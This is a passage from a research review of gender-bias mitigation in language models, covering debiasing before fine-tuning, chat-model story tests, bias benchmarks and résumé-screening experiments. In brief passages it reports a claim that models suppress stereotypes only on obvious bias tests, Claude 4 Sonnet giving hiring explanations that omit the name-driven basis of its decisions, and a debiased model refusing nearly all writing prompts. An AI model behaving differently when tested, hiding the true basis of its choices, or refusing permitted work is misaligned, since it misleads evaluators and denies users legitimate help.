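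min over the model, max over the gender classifier: (occupation loss − gender loss)

(The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward the model for revealing gender.)

Jin and colleagues also ran both rounds of training without debiasing, which separates the effect of debiasing from that of extra training. In a second experiment, they trained the model on biographies first and coreference resolution afterward. The table gives the average TPR gap for the first experiment and the difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences for the second.

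| Training | Biographies, then more biographies: TPR gap | Biographies, then coreference: WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 13.83 | 8.04 |
| Both rounds, no debiasing | 12.59 | 10.54 |
| Both rounds, debiasing in the first | 11.99 | 9.27 |
| Final task only, with debiasing | 9.61 | – |

In the first experiment, the gap fell by 1.84 points, but two thirds of that came from training on more biographies. Debiasing accounted for only 0.60 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs (0.5). Debiasing during the final task reduced the gap by 4.22 points.

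In the second experiment, training on biographies made the coreference system more biased, and debiasing reversed only about half of that increase. The standard deviation of the debiased score was 1.4, so even this partial reduction is uncertain. Another version, which debiased for three kinds of bias together, lowered the WinoBias gap to 4.93, but that figure comes from one run, because the other five did not produce a usable system.

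The paper's positive conclusion rests more on hate speech detection, where classifiers often flag harmless sentences because they mention a group such as Muslims. Jin and colleagues penalized the model for relying on 25 words that refer to groups, then measured how much the false alarm rate differed between groups in artificial test sentences. When both rounds of training used posts from the social network Gab, this measure was 17.67 without debiasing and 10.02 with it. When the first round instead used posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, debiasing reduced the measure less, from 14.00 to 12.23.

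The effect may last because, after debiasing, the group words had little influence on predictions and the gradient of that influence was also small. The first steps of later training would therefore change the influence only slightly. Jin and colleagues measured this only for group words, so it isn't known whether the same happens with gender.

### Evidence that the task data matters more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, altered RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning it on biographies without pronouns. They added random noise to its word vectors, replaced all its weights with random ones, or applied SentenceDebias, which subtracts gender-related directions from the vectors. In a separate test, they left the model unchanged and discarded biographies to balance the numbers of women and men in each occupation. They then compared the final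 disparities across the 28 occupations with those of the unaltered model.

| What changed | Correlation with the original disparities |
|---|---|
| Random weights instead of pretraining | 0.93 |
| Uniform noise in the word vectors | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise in the word vectors | 0.90 |
| SentenceDebias at 50 times normal strength | 0.96 |
| Equal numbers of women and men in the task data | 0.94 |

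At 50 times normal strength, SentenceDebias reverses the gender component and makes it 49 times as large as before, so it doesn't remove more gender information than usual. Even this change had little effect on the final classifier.

High correlations are less convincing evidence than the ratios themselves, because the correlations would also be high if every disparity shrank by half. At every strength of SentenceDebias, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

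The model with random weights shows that the task data alone can produce these disparities, since it had learned no associations beforehand. Pretraining may still contribute to them in pretrained models.

To compare the two influences, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression, shown here without its constants:

ln(TPR ratio, women to men) = −0.018 × (association with "she" before fine-tuning) + 0.633 × (share of biographies with "she")

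If the share of biographies with "she" is ten percentage points higher, the predicted ratio for women is 6.5% higher, because e^0.0633 is about 1.065. Reducing the model's association between nurses and "she" by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved, goes with a ratio only 0.5% higher. If bias transferred, the ratio would be lower when the association is weaker.

In the unaltered model, the earlier associations alone explained 3% of the variation in the outcome, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%. But in the regression with all the pretrained versions, which produced the coefficients above, the two variables together explained less than 9%. The evidence that task data explains more of the disparity than the earlier associations do is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explains most of the total variation.

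The regression also can't show that the share of women causes the disparity. If the share were the cause, balancing the biographies should have removed much of the disparity, but it had little effect. Steed and colleagues suggest that the share only reflects other differences in the text. Discarding some of the men's biographies to balance the data doesn't change how the remaining ones describe men and women.

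### How far the two results conflict

The two papers' results on gender conflict less than their conclusions do. Both groups fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios and found that earlier debiasing had little effect on the final gender gap. Jin and colleagues' larger gains came from hate speech, so the choice of task explains part of the disagreement.

The kind of debiasing may explain more of the difference in results. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to predict occupations without encoding gender, so the model learns the final task in a less biased way. SentenceDebias changes word vectors without reference to any task, and fine-tuning then builds the whole classifier from the task data. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction with Jin and colleagues' work, because in both cases fine-tuning could partly overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

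Using similar data in both rounds of training also seems to help, at least for hate speech. Debiasing lowered the false alarm measure by 43% when both rounds used Gab posts and by 13% when the first used Stormfront. But the training sets also differed in size, and the gender results are too noisy to show a similar pattern. An experiment to separate these explanations would need to test both kinds of debiasing on the same final task.

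### Removing gender information or hiding it

Debiasing a pretrained model may not carry over to a later task, either because it never removed the gender information or because the model learned it again from the task data. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) at the University of Antwerp and KU Leuven tested three methods applied to BERT-large and ALBERT-large before fine-tuning. The methods were CDA, using models Webster and colleagues had already trained; SentenceDebias; and Context-Debias, which retrains a model so that the vectors of words like "nurse" become perpendicular to those of words like "she".

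They measured the remaining gender information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the vectors of male words such as "king" from those of female words such as "queen". They then applied the probe to stereotyped words such as "engineer" and "nurse", in sentences without any listed gendered words. If the vectors held no stereotype, the probe's answers should match the stereotype about half the time.

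The table gives results for BERT-large. The pronoun score is a version of Kurita and colleagues' corrected measure. Zero is ideal for both the pronoun score and SEAT. The TPR gaps are in percentage points and come from 14 occupations in Bias in Bios with very high shares of women or men. In the last column, the task data also included copies with gendered words and names swapped.

| Debiasing before fine-tuning | SEAT | Pronoun score | Probe accuracy | TPR gap | TPR gap, swapped task data |
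|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| Context-Debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 13.2 | 12.1 |

SEAT and the pronoun score gave conflicting results. Context-Debias looked excellent on SEAT but harmful on the pronoun score, while SentenceDebias had no effect on SEAT and a large effect on the pronoun score. None of the methods clearly changed the TPR gap, which has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

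SentenceDebias seems to have weakened the model's encoding of stereotypes without removing it. The probe was almost as accurate as before, but its average confidence fell from 20 percentage points above an even chance to 2. A new classifier can compensate for a weak signal by giving it more weight.

But hiding can't be the whole explanation, because Context-Debias removed much more gender information than the other methods, as measured by the probe, yet its TPR gap was no better. This suggests that the model relearned the disparity from the biographies. Tokpo and colleagues suggest that the method's word list may instead have missed the words that mattered for the task.

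They also swapped the gendered words and names in each test biography and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. With SentenceDebias, the average change fell from 0.051 to 0.007, although the TPR gap stayed the same. The classifier had almost stopped responding to explicit signs of gender but still recognized women and men at different rates, presumably because their biographies differ in other ways. (SentenceDebias continues to act on the sentence's vector in the finished classifier, so this isn't purely an effect of earlier debiasing.)

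Tokpo and colleagues criticize Steed and colleagues for using the pronoun score to check SentenceDebias. They argue that SentenceDebias mainly changes the vectors of the pronouns, so the score falls even if the occupations keep their associations. If so, the debiasing in that experiment may have been weaker than it appeared. But SentenceDebias also scored best on Tokpo and colleagues' proposed alternative measure, and the criticism doesn't affect the result for random weights.

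### Cleaning the task data

If the task data restores the bias, changing that data should help more than changing the model beforehand. In the Antwerp experiment, it helped only slightly more. Swapping gendered words and names in the biographies reduced BERT's TPR gap from 13.5 to 12.2 points, and deleting them reduced it to 12.5. Applying CDA both before and during the task gave the lowest gap, 11.6, but all these differences are within the margin of error.

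Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of Steed and colleagues' work with BERT-base. Balancing the numbers of women and men again had little effect. They then used BERT's vectors to find common words in the biographies that lay close to "he" or "she", and deleted the top 75. The disparity in the pretrained model then fell for every occupation. They show this result only in plots, so its exact size is unclear, but it supports the idea that the wording of the biographies matters more than the numbers of women and men.

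Baksi and colleagues also tried to find gendered text automatically by averaging how far each word's vector extends along the gender direction. This average alone identified the gender of 96% of the biographies. If the pronouns were still in the text, they could account for much of that accuracy. Deleting every word above a chosen score reduced the disparities about as much as deleting the 75 words.

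### Debiasing generative models before a task

Most of this evidence comes from masked models with about 100 to 350 million parameters. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. They trained the models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If p_s and p_a are the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers, the loss for one question is

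loss = λ₁ ln p_s − λ₂ ln p_a + λ₃ (p_s − p_a)² + λ₄ × (change in predictions on neutral text)

The λs are adjustable weights. The first two terms move probability from the stereotypical answer to the anti-stereotypical one, and the third keeps the two answers' probabilities close. Without the third term, Gemma chose the anti-stereotypical answer essentially every time. With it, the average difference between the two answers' probabilities, scaled to sum to 1, fell on held-out questions from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi. Arzaghi and colleagues report that bias also fell on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which include names and pronouns absent from the training questions.

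They then fine-tuned the models on three sets of records rewritten as text to predict employment (ACS Employment), an income above $50,000 (Adult) or credit risk (German Credit). The table shows equalized odds before and after the earlier debiasing. This measures how much error rates differ between women and men, so lower is better.

| Model | ACS Employment | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
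| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Fairness improved in eight of the nine comparisons, and in 23 of 27 across three fairness measures, so the direction is more consistent than in the BERT experiments. But the improvements are much smaller than the reductions from the earlier debiasing. The difference on the loan questions and similar ones fell by 85% to 93%, while equalized odds on the two larger datasets fell by 4% to 11%. German Credit, the smallest dataset, gave the most erratic results.

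Adding copies of the task data with the gender changed improved equalized odds by 0% to 24% on the two larger datasets. This was better than earlier debiasing for Phi on Adult, where the score fell to 0.305, but worse in the other five comparisons. These results don't support the claim that changing the task data generally works better.

In another version, Arzaghi and colleagues froze the language models and trained only a simple classifier on their vectors, so fine-tuning couldn't overwrite the debiasing. Equalized odds on the two larger datasets still improved by only 1% to 9%, which suggests that overwriting is probably not the main obstacle. The records state each person's sex, so a new classifier can learn from them how sex relates to income or employment, regardless of what the language model associates with unpaid loans.

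With frozen models on ACS Employment, combining both methods improved Llama's score much more than either did alone. The score fell from 0.268 to 0.167 with both, compared with 0.258 after earlier debiasing alone and 0.262 with the changed task data alone. The combination also helped Gemma and Phi on this dataset, but it helped much less on Adult or when the models were fine-tuned.

### Biases that outlast later training

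Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, object that the evidence against bias transfer comes mostly from fine-tuned masked models, and that many earlier studies used different measures before and after training. Two unrelated measures can correlate poorly even if the bias carries over. They measured bias the same way throughout, as how much more often a model chose an occupation in WinoBias sentences with "he" than with "she".

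They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained to follow requests. Instruction tuning reduced the biases somewhat, but for Mistral and Falcon the correlation between the two versions' biases was above 0.98. The occupations that leaned most toward one gender before the training still did so afterward. (The correlation was also at least 0.94 when the researchers changed only the prompt, which a later section covers.) They didn't debias the models first, so the results are evidence that bias can survive later training but don't test whether debiasing can.

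These results are consistent with those of Steed and colleagues if later training mainly changes associations that its data contains evidence about. Biographies contain a lot of evidence about gender and occupation, while instruction data probably contains much less. A second experiment by Steed and colleagues, on detecting toxic comments, also supports this explanation. When they deleted every comment containing words such as "gay" from the task data, the pretrained model's disparities between groups hardly changed, and their correlation with the original disparities was 0.93. For a model without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09.

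By this reasoning, debiasing a model before fine-tuning should matter most for words and groups that rarely appear in the task data. Researchers could test this directly by debiasing a model, fine-tuning it on biographies from only half of the occupations, and then measuring its pronoun preferences for all of them.

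## Chat models fine-tuned against gender bias, then asked to write stories

What people ask a chat model to write may look nothing like the short test items that developers used to debias it. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, fine-tuned three chat models on examples from well-known bias datasets. They then asked the models to continue sentences like "My friend is a nurse" and to write bedtime stories and reading exercises for people learning English. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning greatly reduced gender bias in the continuations and the reading exercises but not in the stories.

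### The training examples

The other two models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Bouchouchi and colleagues took more than 12,000 examples from WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BBQ and GenderAlign, and rewrote each one as a prompt with a desired answer. They trained for three passes over these examples using LoRA, which changes only small matrices added to the model. Llama's general abilities stayed about the same after training. Its score went from 50.1% to 50.6% on MMLU, a set of knowledge questions, and from 44.5% to 43.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

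GenderAlign is the only one of the five datasets made specifically for training chat models. To build it, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with 4,247 short texts that express or discuss gender bias, taken from two datasets and five books. They had GPT-3.5 turn these into about 8,000 questions with unbiased answers. A version of Llama 2 without safety training then answered the same questions, and models are trained on each pair of answers to prefer the one from GPT-3.5. In one example, the user suggests that it is normal for women to cook at home, and in the rejected answer Llama 2 agrees that this is their traditional role.

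Human reviewers found gender bias in only 50.4% of the rejected answers in GenderAlign. In the other pairs, the preferred answer is simply better, so the dataset teaches general quality as well as fairness. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 2 was less biased after training on GenderAlign than after training on an older, general safety dataset. However, one of their main tests used questions set aside from GenderAlign, and GPT-3.5 was one of the judges.

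### Measuring outputs and internal vectors with the same prompts

Bouchouchi and colleagues combined 14 professions with six neutral openings, such as "My friend" and "A person I met". The model continued each sentence ten times, which gave 60 short texts per profession. A larger Llama model then labeled each text as female, male or neutral. It had instructions to rely on explicit words like "she" or "father" and to ignore names and professions. The score for a profession e is

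bias(e) = (n_F − n_M) / (n_F + n_M + n_N)

where n_F, n_M and n_N are the numbers of female, male and neutral texts. A score of +1 means that every text was about a woman, and −1 that every text was about a man. The polarization score summarizes all M professions:

polarization = (1/M) Σ_e |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

Here μ is the average of the bias scores. If nurses score +0.9 and electricians −0.9, μ is zero and polarization is 0.9. If they score +0.9 and +0.1, μ is 0.5 and polarization is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. A model that wrote about women in every case would have a polarization of zero, even though the definition used here counts that as gender bias too.

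For encoded bias, the researchers took the model's internal vector at the last token of the same prompts. They measured how far it extends along the gender direction and averaged the result over the six openings. If s(e) is this average for profession e, then

encoded polarization = (standard deviation of s(e) over the professions) / (average length of the vectors)

They calculated this separately for each layer and divided by the length to make the layers comparable. They repeated the calculation with 200 random directions to find out what values chance would produce. They also tested 16 sports, which often carry gender stereotypes, and four control topics that mostly don't: months, languages, diseases and colors.

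### Less bias in the output, little change inside

Before fine-tuning, Llama's continuations about nurses and secretaries were almost all about women. Electricians scored −0.90, meaning texts about men outnumbered texts about women by 54 out of 60. After fine-tuning, the score was −0.17, a difference of ten texts. The control topics barely changed. Giving the fine-tuned model an adversarial instruction brought the bias back.

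Neutral texts count as unbiased, so the score can't show how the improvement came about. Electricians would score −0.17 with 10 texts about men and 50 neutral ones, or with 35 about men and 25 about women. In the first case, the model would still make every electrician a man whenever it mentioned gender. Bouchouchi and colleagues report that the texts became more neutral overall, and in one of their examples a secretary changes from "she" to "they". Avoiding gender is a reasonable way to continue a neutral sentence, but it only helps where the text doesn't need a gendered word.

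Encoded polarization for professions and sports fell after fine-tuning but stayed above the range for random directions. The professions also kept nearly the same order. Those the fine-tuned model placed furthest toward the female end were generally the ones the original model had written about as women. Without a comparison model fine-tuned on ordinary text, it isn't clear whether the debiasing examples caused the small decline in encoded polarization.

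Within the original model, the ranking of professions by encoded bias closely matched their ranking by expressed bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found little relationship between the two. These results can both hold because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared different models, while Bouchouchi and colleagues compared professions within one model. The original and fine-tuned versions of Llama also show a weak relationship between models, since their outputs differed greatly while their internal vectors differed much less.

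To test whether Llama uses the encoded information, the researchers removed the gender direction from every layer's vectors while the original model was writing. Polarization for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as after fine-tuning. The direction therefore influences the gender Llama gives people. The researchers don't report testing whether the edited model would still use "she" for someone's mother.

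### Reading exercises and bedtime stories

For the longer texts, Bouchouchi and colleagues used the same 14 professions in prompts such as "Write a bedtime story about a nurse". Some story prompts asked about a child who wants to enter the profession. Each task had six versions of the prompt, with ten texts of up to 100 tokens for each version.

Fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 in the reading exercises, but polarization didn't fall in the stories. The professions were the same in every task, so unfamiliar professions can't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that the debiasing did not generalize to the more complex task of writing a story.

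Bias may also have remained in the stories because a story leaves less room to avoid gender. Before fine-tuning, Llama introduced a librarian named Emily in one of the reading exercises. Afterward, it described what librarians do in general and used "they". A bedtime story needs a main character, who usually has a name and a pronoun, and the fine-tuned model still wrote about a nurse named Emma and "her work". If fine-tuning mainly taught Llama to leave gender out, bias would fall in the exercises and remain in the stories. One could check this by recalculating the scores without the neutral texts, as (n_F − n_M) / (n_F + n_M). If the exercises then showed as much bias as before fine-tuning, the training would have changed how often Llama mentions gender but not which gender it chooses.

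Removing the gender direction from the original model did reduce bias in the stories, so the associations in the vectors affect stories too. This makes it more plausible that bias persisted in the stories because fine-tuning left those associations mostly in place.

The drop in the short continuations may also overstate how well the method would work for other professions. At least seven of the 14, including nurse, teacher and manager, are among the 40 occupations in WinoBias, one of the five training datasets. Bouchouchi and colleagues don't report checking which test professions appear in the training examples. Electrician isn't a WinoBias occupation, but it could appear in another of the datasets.

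The study also covers only fourteen professions, and all three models are small by current standards. Fine-tuning worked less well in Mistral, even on the short continuations. All the output scores depend on the automatic labels. The researchers checked a subset of these by hand but did not give an error rate.

### One-word tests and longer texts

The difference between the exercises and the stories raises the question of whether any quick test can predict bias in longer texts. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, studied this in models that they had not debiased. Their short test prompts a model with text like "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female words coming next. For longer texts, they asked the models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have an occupation, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers,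 and short paragraphs for English learners. They call these longer tests RUTEd (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations.

They used the 40 WinoBias occupations and generated at least 30 texts of each kind per occupation. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. Let p_m and p_f be the male and female shares for an occupation, and p_s and p_a the shares that match and contradict its stereotype. The three measures, averaged over M occupations, are

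neutrality = (1/M) Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/M) Σ (p_s − p_a)

A neutral model scores 0 on the neutrality measure, despite the measure's name. A model that wrote only about men would score 1 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype, because half the occupations are stereotypically female.

Lum and colleagues ranked seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families on the one-word test and on each kind of longer text. The table shows the correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means they tend to be reversed.

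| Longer text | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Paragraphs for learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A comparison of individual occupations within the Llama 2 models used more data points and also found no relationship.

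The short test may be part of the problem. "His" is a strange word to follow "accountant is", and the test scales the male and female probabilities to sum to 1 even if both are tiny. A test with a more natural prompt, such as OccuGender's "I have a friend who is a firefighter", might better predict results on longer texts. Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of the short test with the Llama 2 models, but the correlations stayed low, and the results varied more between these wordings than between wordings of the longer tasks.

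Results on one longer task didn't predict results on another either. The average correlation was 0.04 between stories and user descriptions, 0.06 between stories and paragraphs for learners, and 0.18 between user descriptions and paragraphs. These figures also come from a small sample, but they fit the result for fine-tuned Llama, where low bias in reading exercises did not mean low bias in stories. They also suggest that replacing a short benchmark with one realistic task wouldn't solve the problem, because the model might behave differently in other tasks.

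### Do models behave better on obvious bias tests?

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, propose a more specific reason why results vary between tasks. They argue that safety training teaches models to recognize obvious bias tests and suppress stereotypes in them, while the same stereotypes still appear elsewhere. The researchers, who work at Enkrypt AI, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot AI on nine kinds of bias.

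Two of the seven tasks directly ask for a judgment about groups. In one, the model chooses which of two people should get a role or resource. In the other, it decides which of two statements is more plausible. Four are less direct and include filling in a blank, completing a sentence and continuing a story. The seventh, a longer text, falls in between. The score is the percentage of answered prompts in which the model gave a stereotypical answer. The table shows the average score for the two direct tasks and for the four indirect ones.

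| Model | Direct tasks | Indirect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.8 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.3 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 90.8 | 78.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 78.3 | 83.1 |

Four of the seven models scored higher on the direct tasks, but if the argument were right, scores should be higher on the indirect tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 supports the argument best, scoring 15.6% when judging plausibility and 87.1% when completing sentences. GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern, scoring 100% when choosing between people and 57.4% when completing sentences.

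Kumar and colleagues attribute such cases to refusals, which the score leaves out. On average, the models refused 16.1% of the prompts that asked them to choose between people, compared with 9.7% of the sentence completions. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that models are somewhat more likely to refuse when the test is obvious. When they did choose, they nearly always chose the stereotypical person. But some of these scores rest on very few answers. GPT-OSS-120B's 100% is based on 136 answers to 2,478 prompts, far fewer than the refusal rates suggest.

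The averages also mix tasks with different baselines. Kumar and colleagues treat 50% as neutral throughout, which makes sense for a choice between two people. But the fill-in-the-blank task offers a longer list of groups, so random choice would usually score well below 50%. The story continuation task offers a stereotypical option, a neutral one and an irrelevant one, and a model that always picked the neutral option would score zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 98.9% on the fill-in-the-blank task and 14.9% on story continuation, although both count as indirect.

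The evidence that stereotyping depends on the task is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it depends on whether the task looks like a bias test. For gender, the average over all tasks and models was 65.4%, ranging from 45.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.1% for Grok with reasoning. These averages can't show whether gender follows the proposed pattern. The companies also don't publish everything they did in training, so outsiders can't tell which differences come from debiasing.

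### When training on gender changes other biases

Training a model on one kind of bias may also affect others, for better or worse. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on BBQ's questions about men and women, then tested them on its questions about other groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), the same method that Zhang and colleagues used with GenderAlign. For a question x with a right answer y₊ and a wrong answer y₋, the loss is

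loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − ln(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

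The 3,847 training questions produced 7,694 pairs of answers. In BBQ, the right answer to an ambiguous question is always neutral. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous questions answered correctly before and after training.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 88.6 → 99.4 | 69.6 → 89.4 | 99.4 → 100 |
| Transgender people | 89.0 → 93.5 | 66.4 → 70.4 | 96.3 → 97.0 |
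| Race or ethnicity | 88.7 → 95.3 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 94.8 → 96.3 |
| Age | 74.6 → 76.6 | 42.1 → 48.4 | 69.4 → 77.8 |
| Disability | 76.9 → 79.1 | 50.8 → 46.8 | 91.1 → 95.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 67.8 | 94.4 → 94.2 |
| Physical appearance | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |

(The paper prints other starting figures for Qwen on transgender people and sexual orientation, but they conflict with its totals. The table uses the figures that the totals imply.)

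Training on gender often helped with other groups, especially on questions about race. But accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points, and Llama also got worse on disability and sexual orientation. These drops don't show in the average over ambiguous and clear questions, which rose for every group in every model.

The benefit was uneven even within gender. Llama improved by 19.8 points on new questions about men and women but by only 3.9 points on questions about transgender people, which Paraschou and colleagues had deliberately kept out of training. The smaller improvement wasn't statistically significant.

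The models may have lost accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance because they became more willing to name a person in general, rather than more prejudiced. That would also raise accuracy on clear questions about appearance, which rose by 25.1 points in Mistral, 20.3 in Llama and 8.8 in Qwen. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the new wrong answers matched stereotypes, so it can't establish whether stereotypes also grew stronger. The gains could also partly reflect practice with the multiple-choice format, which all the questions share.

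In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) report only benefits for other groups. They fine-tuned models on written procedures based on psychological research into reducing prejudice. In one procedure, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it is unfair and replaces it with a fairer statement, such as that leadership depends on skills and experience. Each training run used 500 such examples and 100 ordinary instructions. Training Llama 3.1 8B on gender alone reduced its bias on other dimensions by up to 14.8.

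The paper gives the 14.8 reduction both as a percentage and as percentage points, and it isn't clear which is correct. The original Llama's stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs was 65.2%, or 15.2 points from neutral. A reduction of 14.8 points would shrink that gap to 0.4 points, while a reduction of 14.8% would shrink it to 13.0.

The description of this transfer result also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of a second step, in which the model revises its own answer following one of the procedures. Raj and colleagues did separate the two in the main experiments, and training contributed little. Across three models and six bias measures, scores clearly improved with training alone in two of 18 comparisons and clearly worsened in one. On CrowS-Pairs, training alone moved Llama 3.1 8B about 0.7 points closer to neutral, while training and revision together moved it 15.0 points.

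When asked to write freely, the model trained with revision refused or deflected almost every prompt. Raj and colleagues collected 50 continuations from each version of Llama and had GPT-5.5 rate them for harm, from 0 to 6, and for refusing or deflecting, from 0 to 2. Training alone lowered the harm score from 0.96 to 0.76 and left the refusal score at 0.10. Training with revision lowered the harm score to 0.10 but raised the refusal score to 1.94.

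## Anti-bias prompts and internal edits tested in new contexts

Many employers use chat models that they can't retrain, so the easiest way to reduce bias is to tell the model not to discriminate. Another option is to edit the model's internal vectors while it runs. Neither method changes the training data or the model's weights, but both could fail as CDA does, by working only in situations like those they were developed in. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested both methods on hiring decisions.

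### The same résumé under different names

Karvonen and Marks used between 111 and 120 real résumés for information technology jobs, depending on the test. Each résumé appeared with male and female names and pronouns, and with names typical of Black and White Americans, such as Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model decided whether to interview each candidate. Since the qualifications stayed the same, any consistent difference in interview rates came from the names and pronouns.

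Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and another warned it against both favoring and harming historically disadvantaged groups. The plain version of the test gave little information about the employer. The realistic versions added a company's name and text about its culture from its careers page, and some also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

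The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for women than for men, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favored men. The last column shows the result of the internal edit, which Karvonen and Marks could apply only to the four open models.

| Model | Plain test | With details about Meta | With details and internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
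| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 4.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

When the prompt included details about Meta, all seven models favored women, although Gemma 2 barely did. Karvonen and Marks report racial differences of up to 12% in interview rates, with the models favoring Black candidates over White ones. For gender, the largest average gap was 7.8 points, which occurred in both GPT-4o and Gemini when the prompt described Meta, demanded high selectivity and asked for brief reasoning before the decision. With one of the four instructions, Gemini accepted 49.5% of the women and 35.6% of the men.

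Meta's careers page has passages about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor women. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, the preference remained about as strong. The models didn't mention this preference in their written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

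The added details may have exposed a preference that the plain test missed because the model accepted most candidates. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the plain test and 40% with the details about Meta. When a model accepts nearly everyone, there are few borderline candidates whose gender could change the outcome. The tests with written reasoning fit this explanation. With Meta's details alone, Gemini accepted 87% of candidates and favored women by 1.0 point. When it also had to be selective, it accepted 47% and favored women by 7.8 points.

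The published results show that substantial bias can remain despite anti-bias instructions. They don't include a run without these instructions, so they don't show how much the instructions reduced bias in either version of the test.

A Japanese experiment in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) did include such a comparison. Five models rated 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under 12 female and 12 male names. The ratings averaged 0.16 points higher for women, and 0.14 points higher when the prompt told the models to ignore names and gender. This reduction wasn't statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for one of about 0.07 points, or 40% of the original gap. Removing the names eliminated the gap because it made the male and female versions identical, but GPT-4o then refused to rate 42% of the résumés.

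### Moving internal vectors to a midpoint

To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks first needed a gender direction. They took it from an existing set of artificial decision scenarios, each about a paragraph long, on subjects such as hiring and credit. The procedure has four steps, which they repeated for race:

1. Run the model on scenarios about men and on scenarios about women, and average its internal vectors for each group.
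2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry of the result by that entry's usual variation, then scale the whole vector to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average vector extends along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every internal vector to that midpoint:

v' = v − (v·u − b)u

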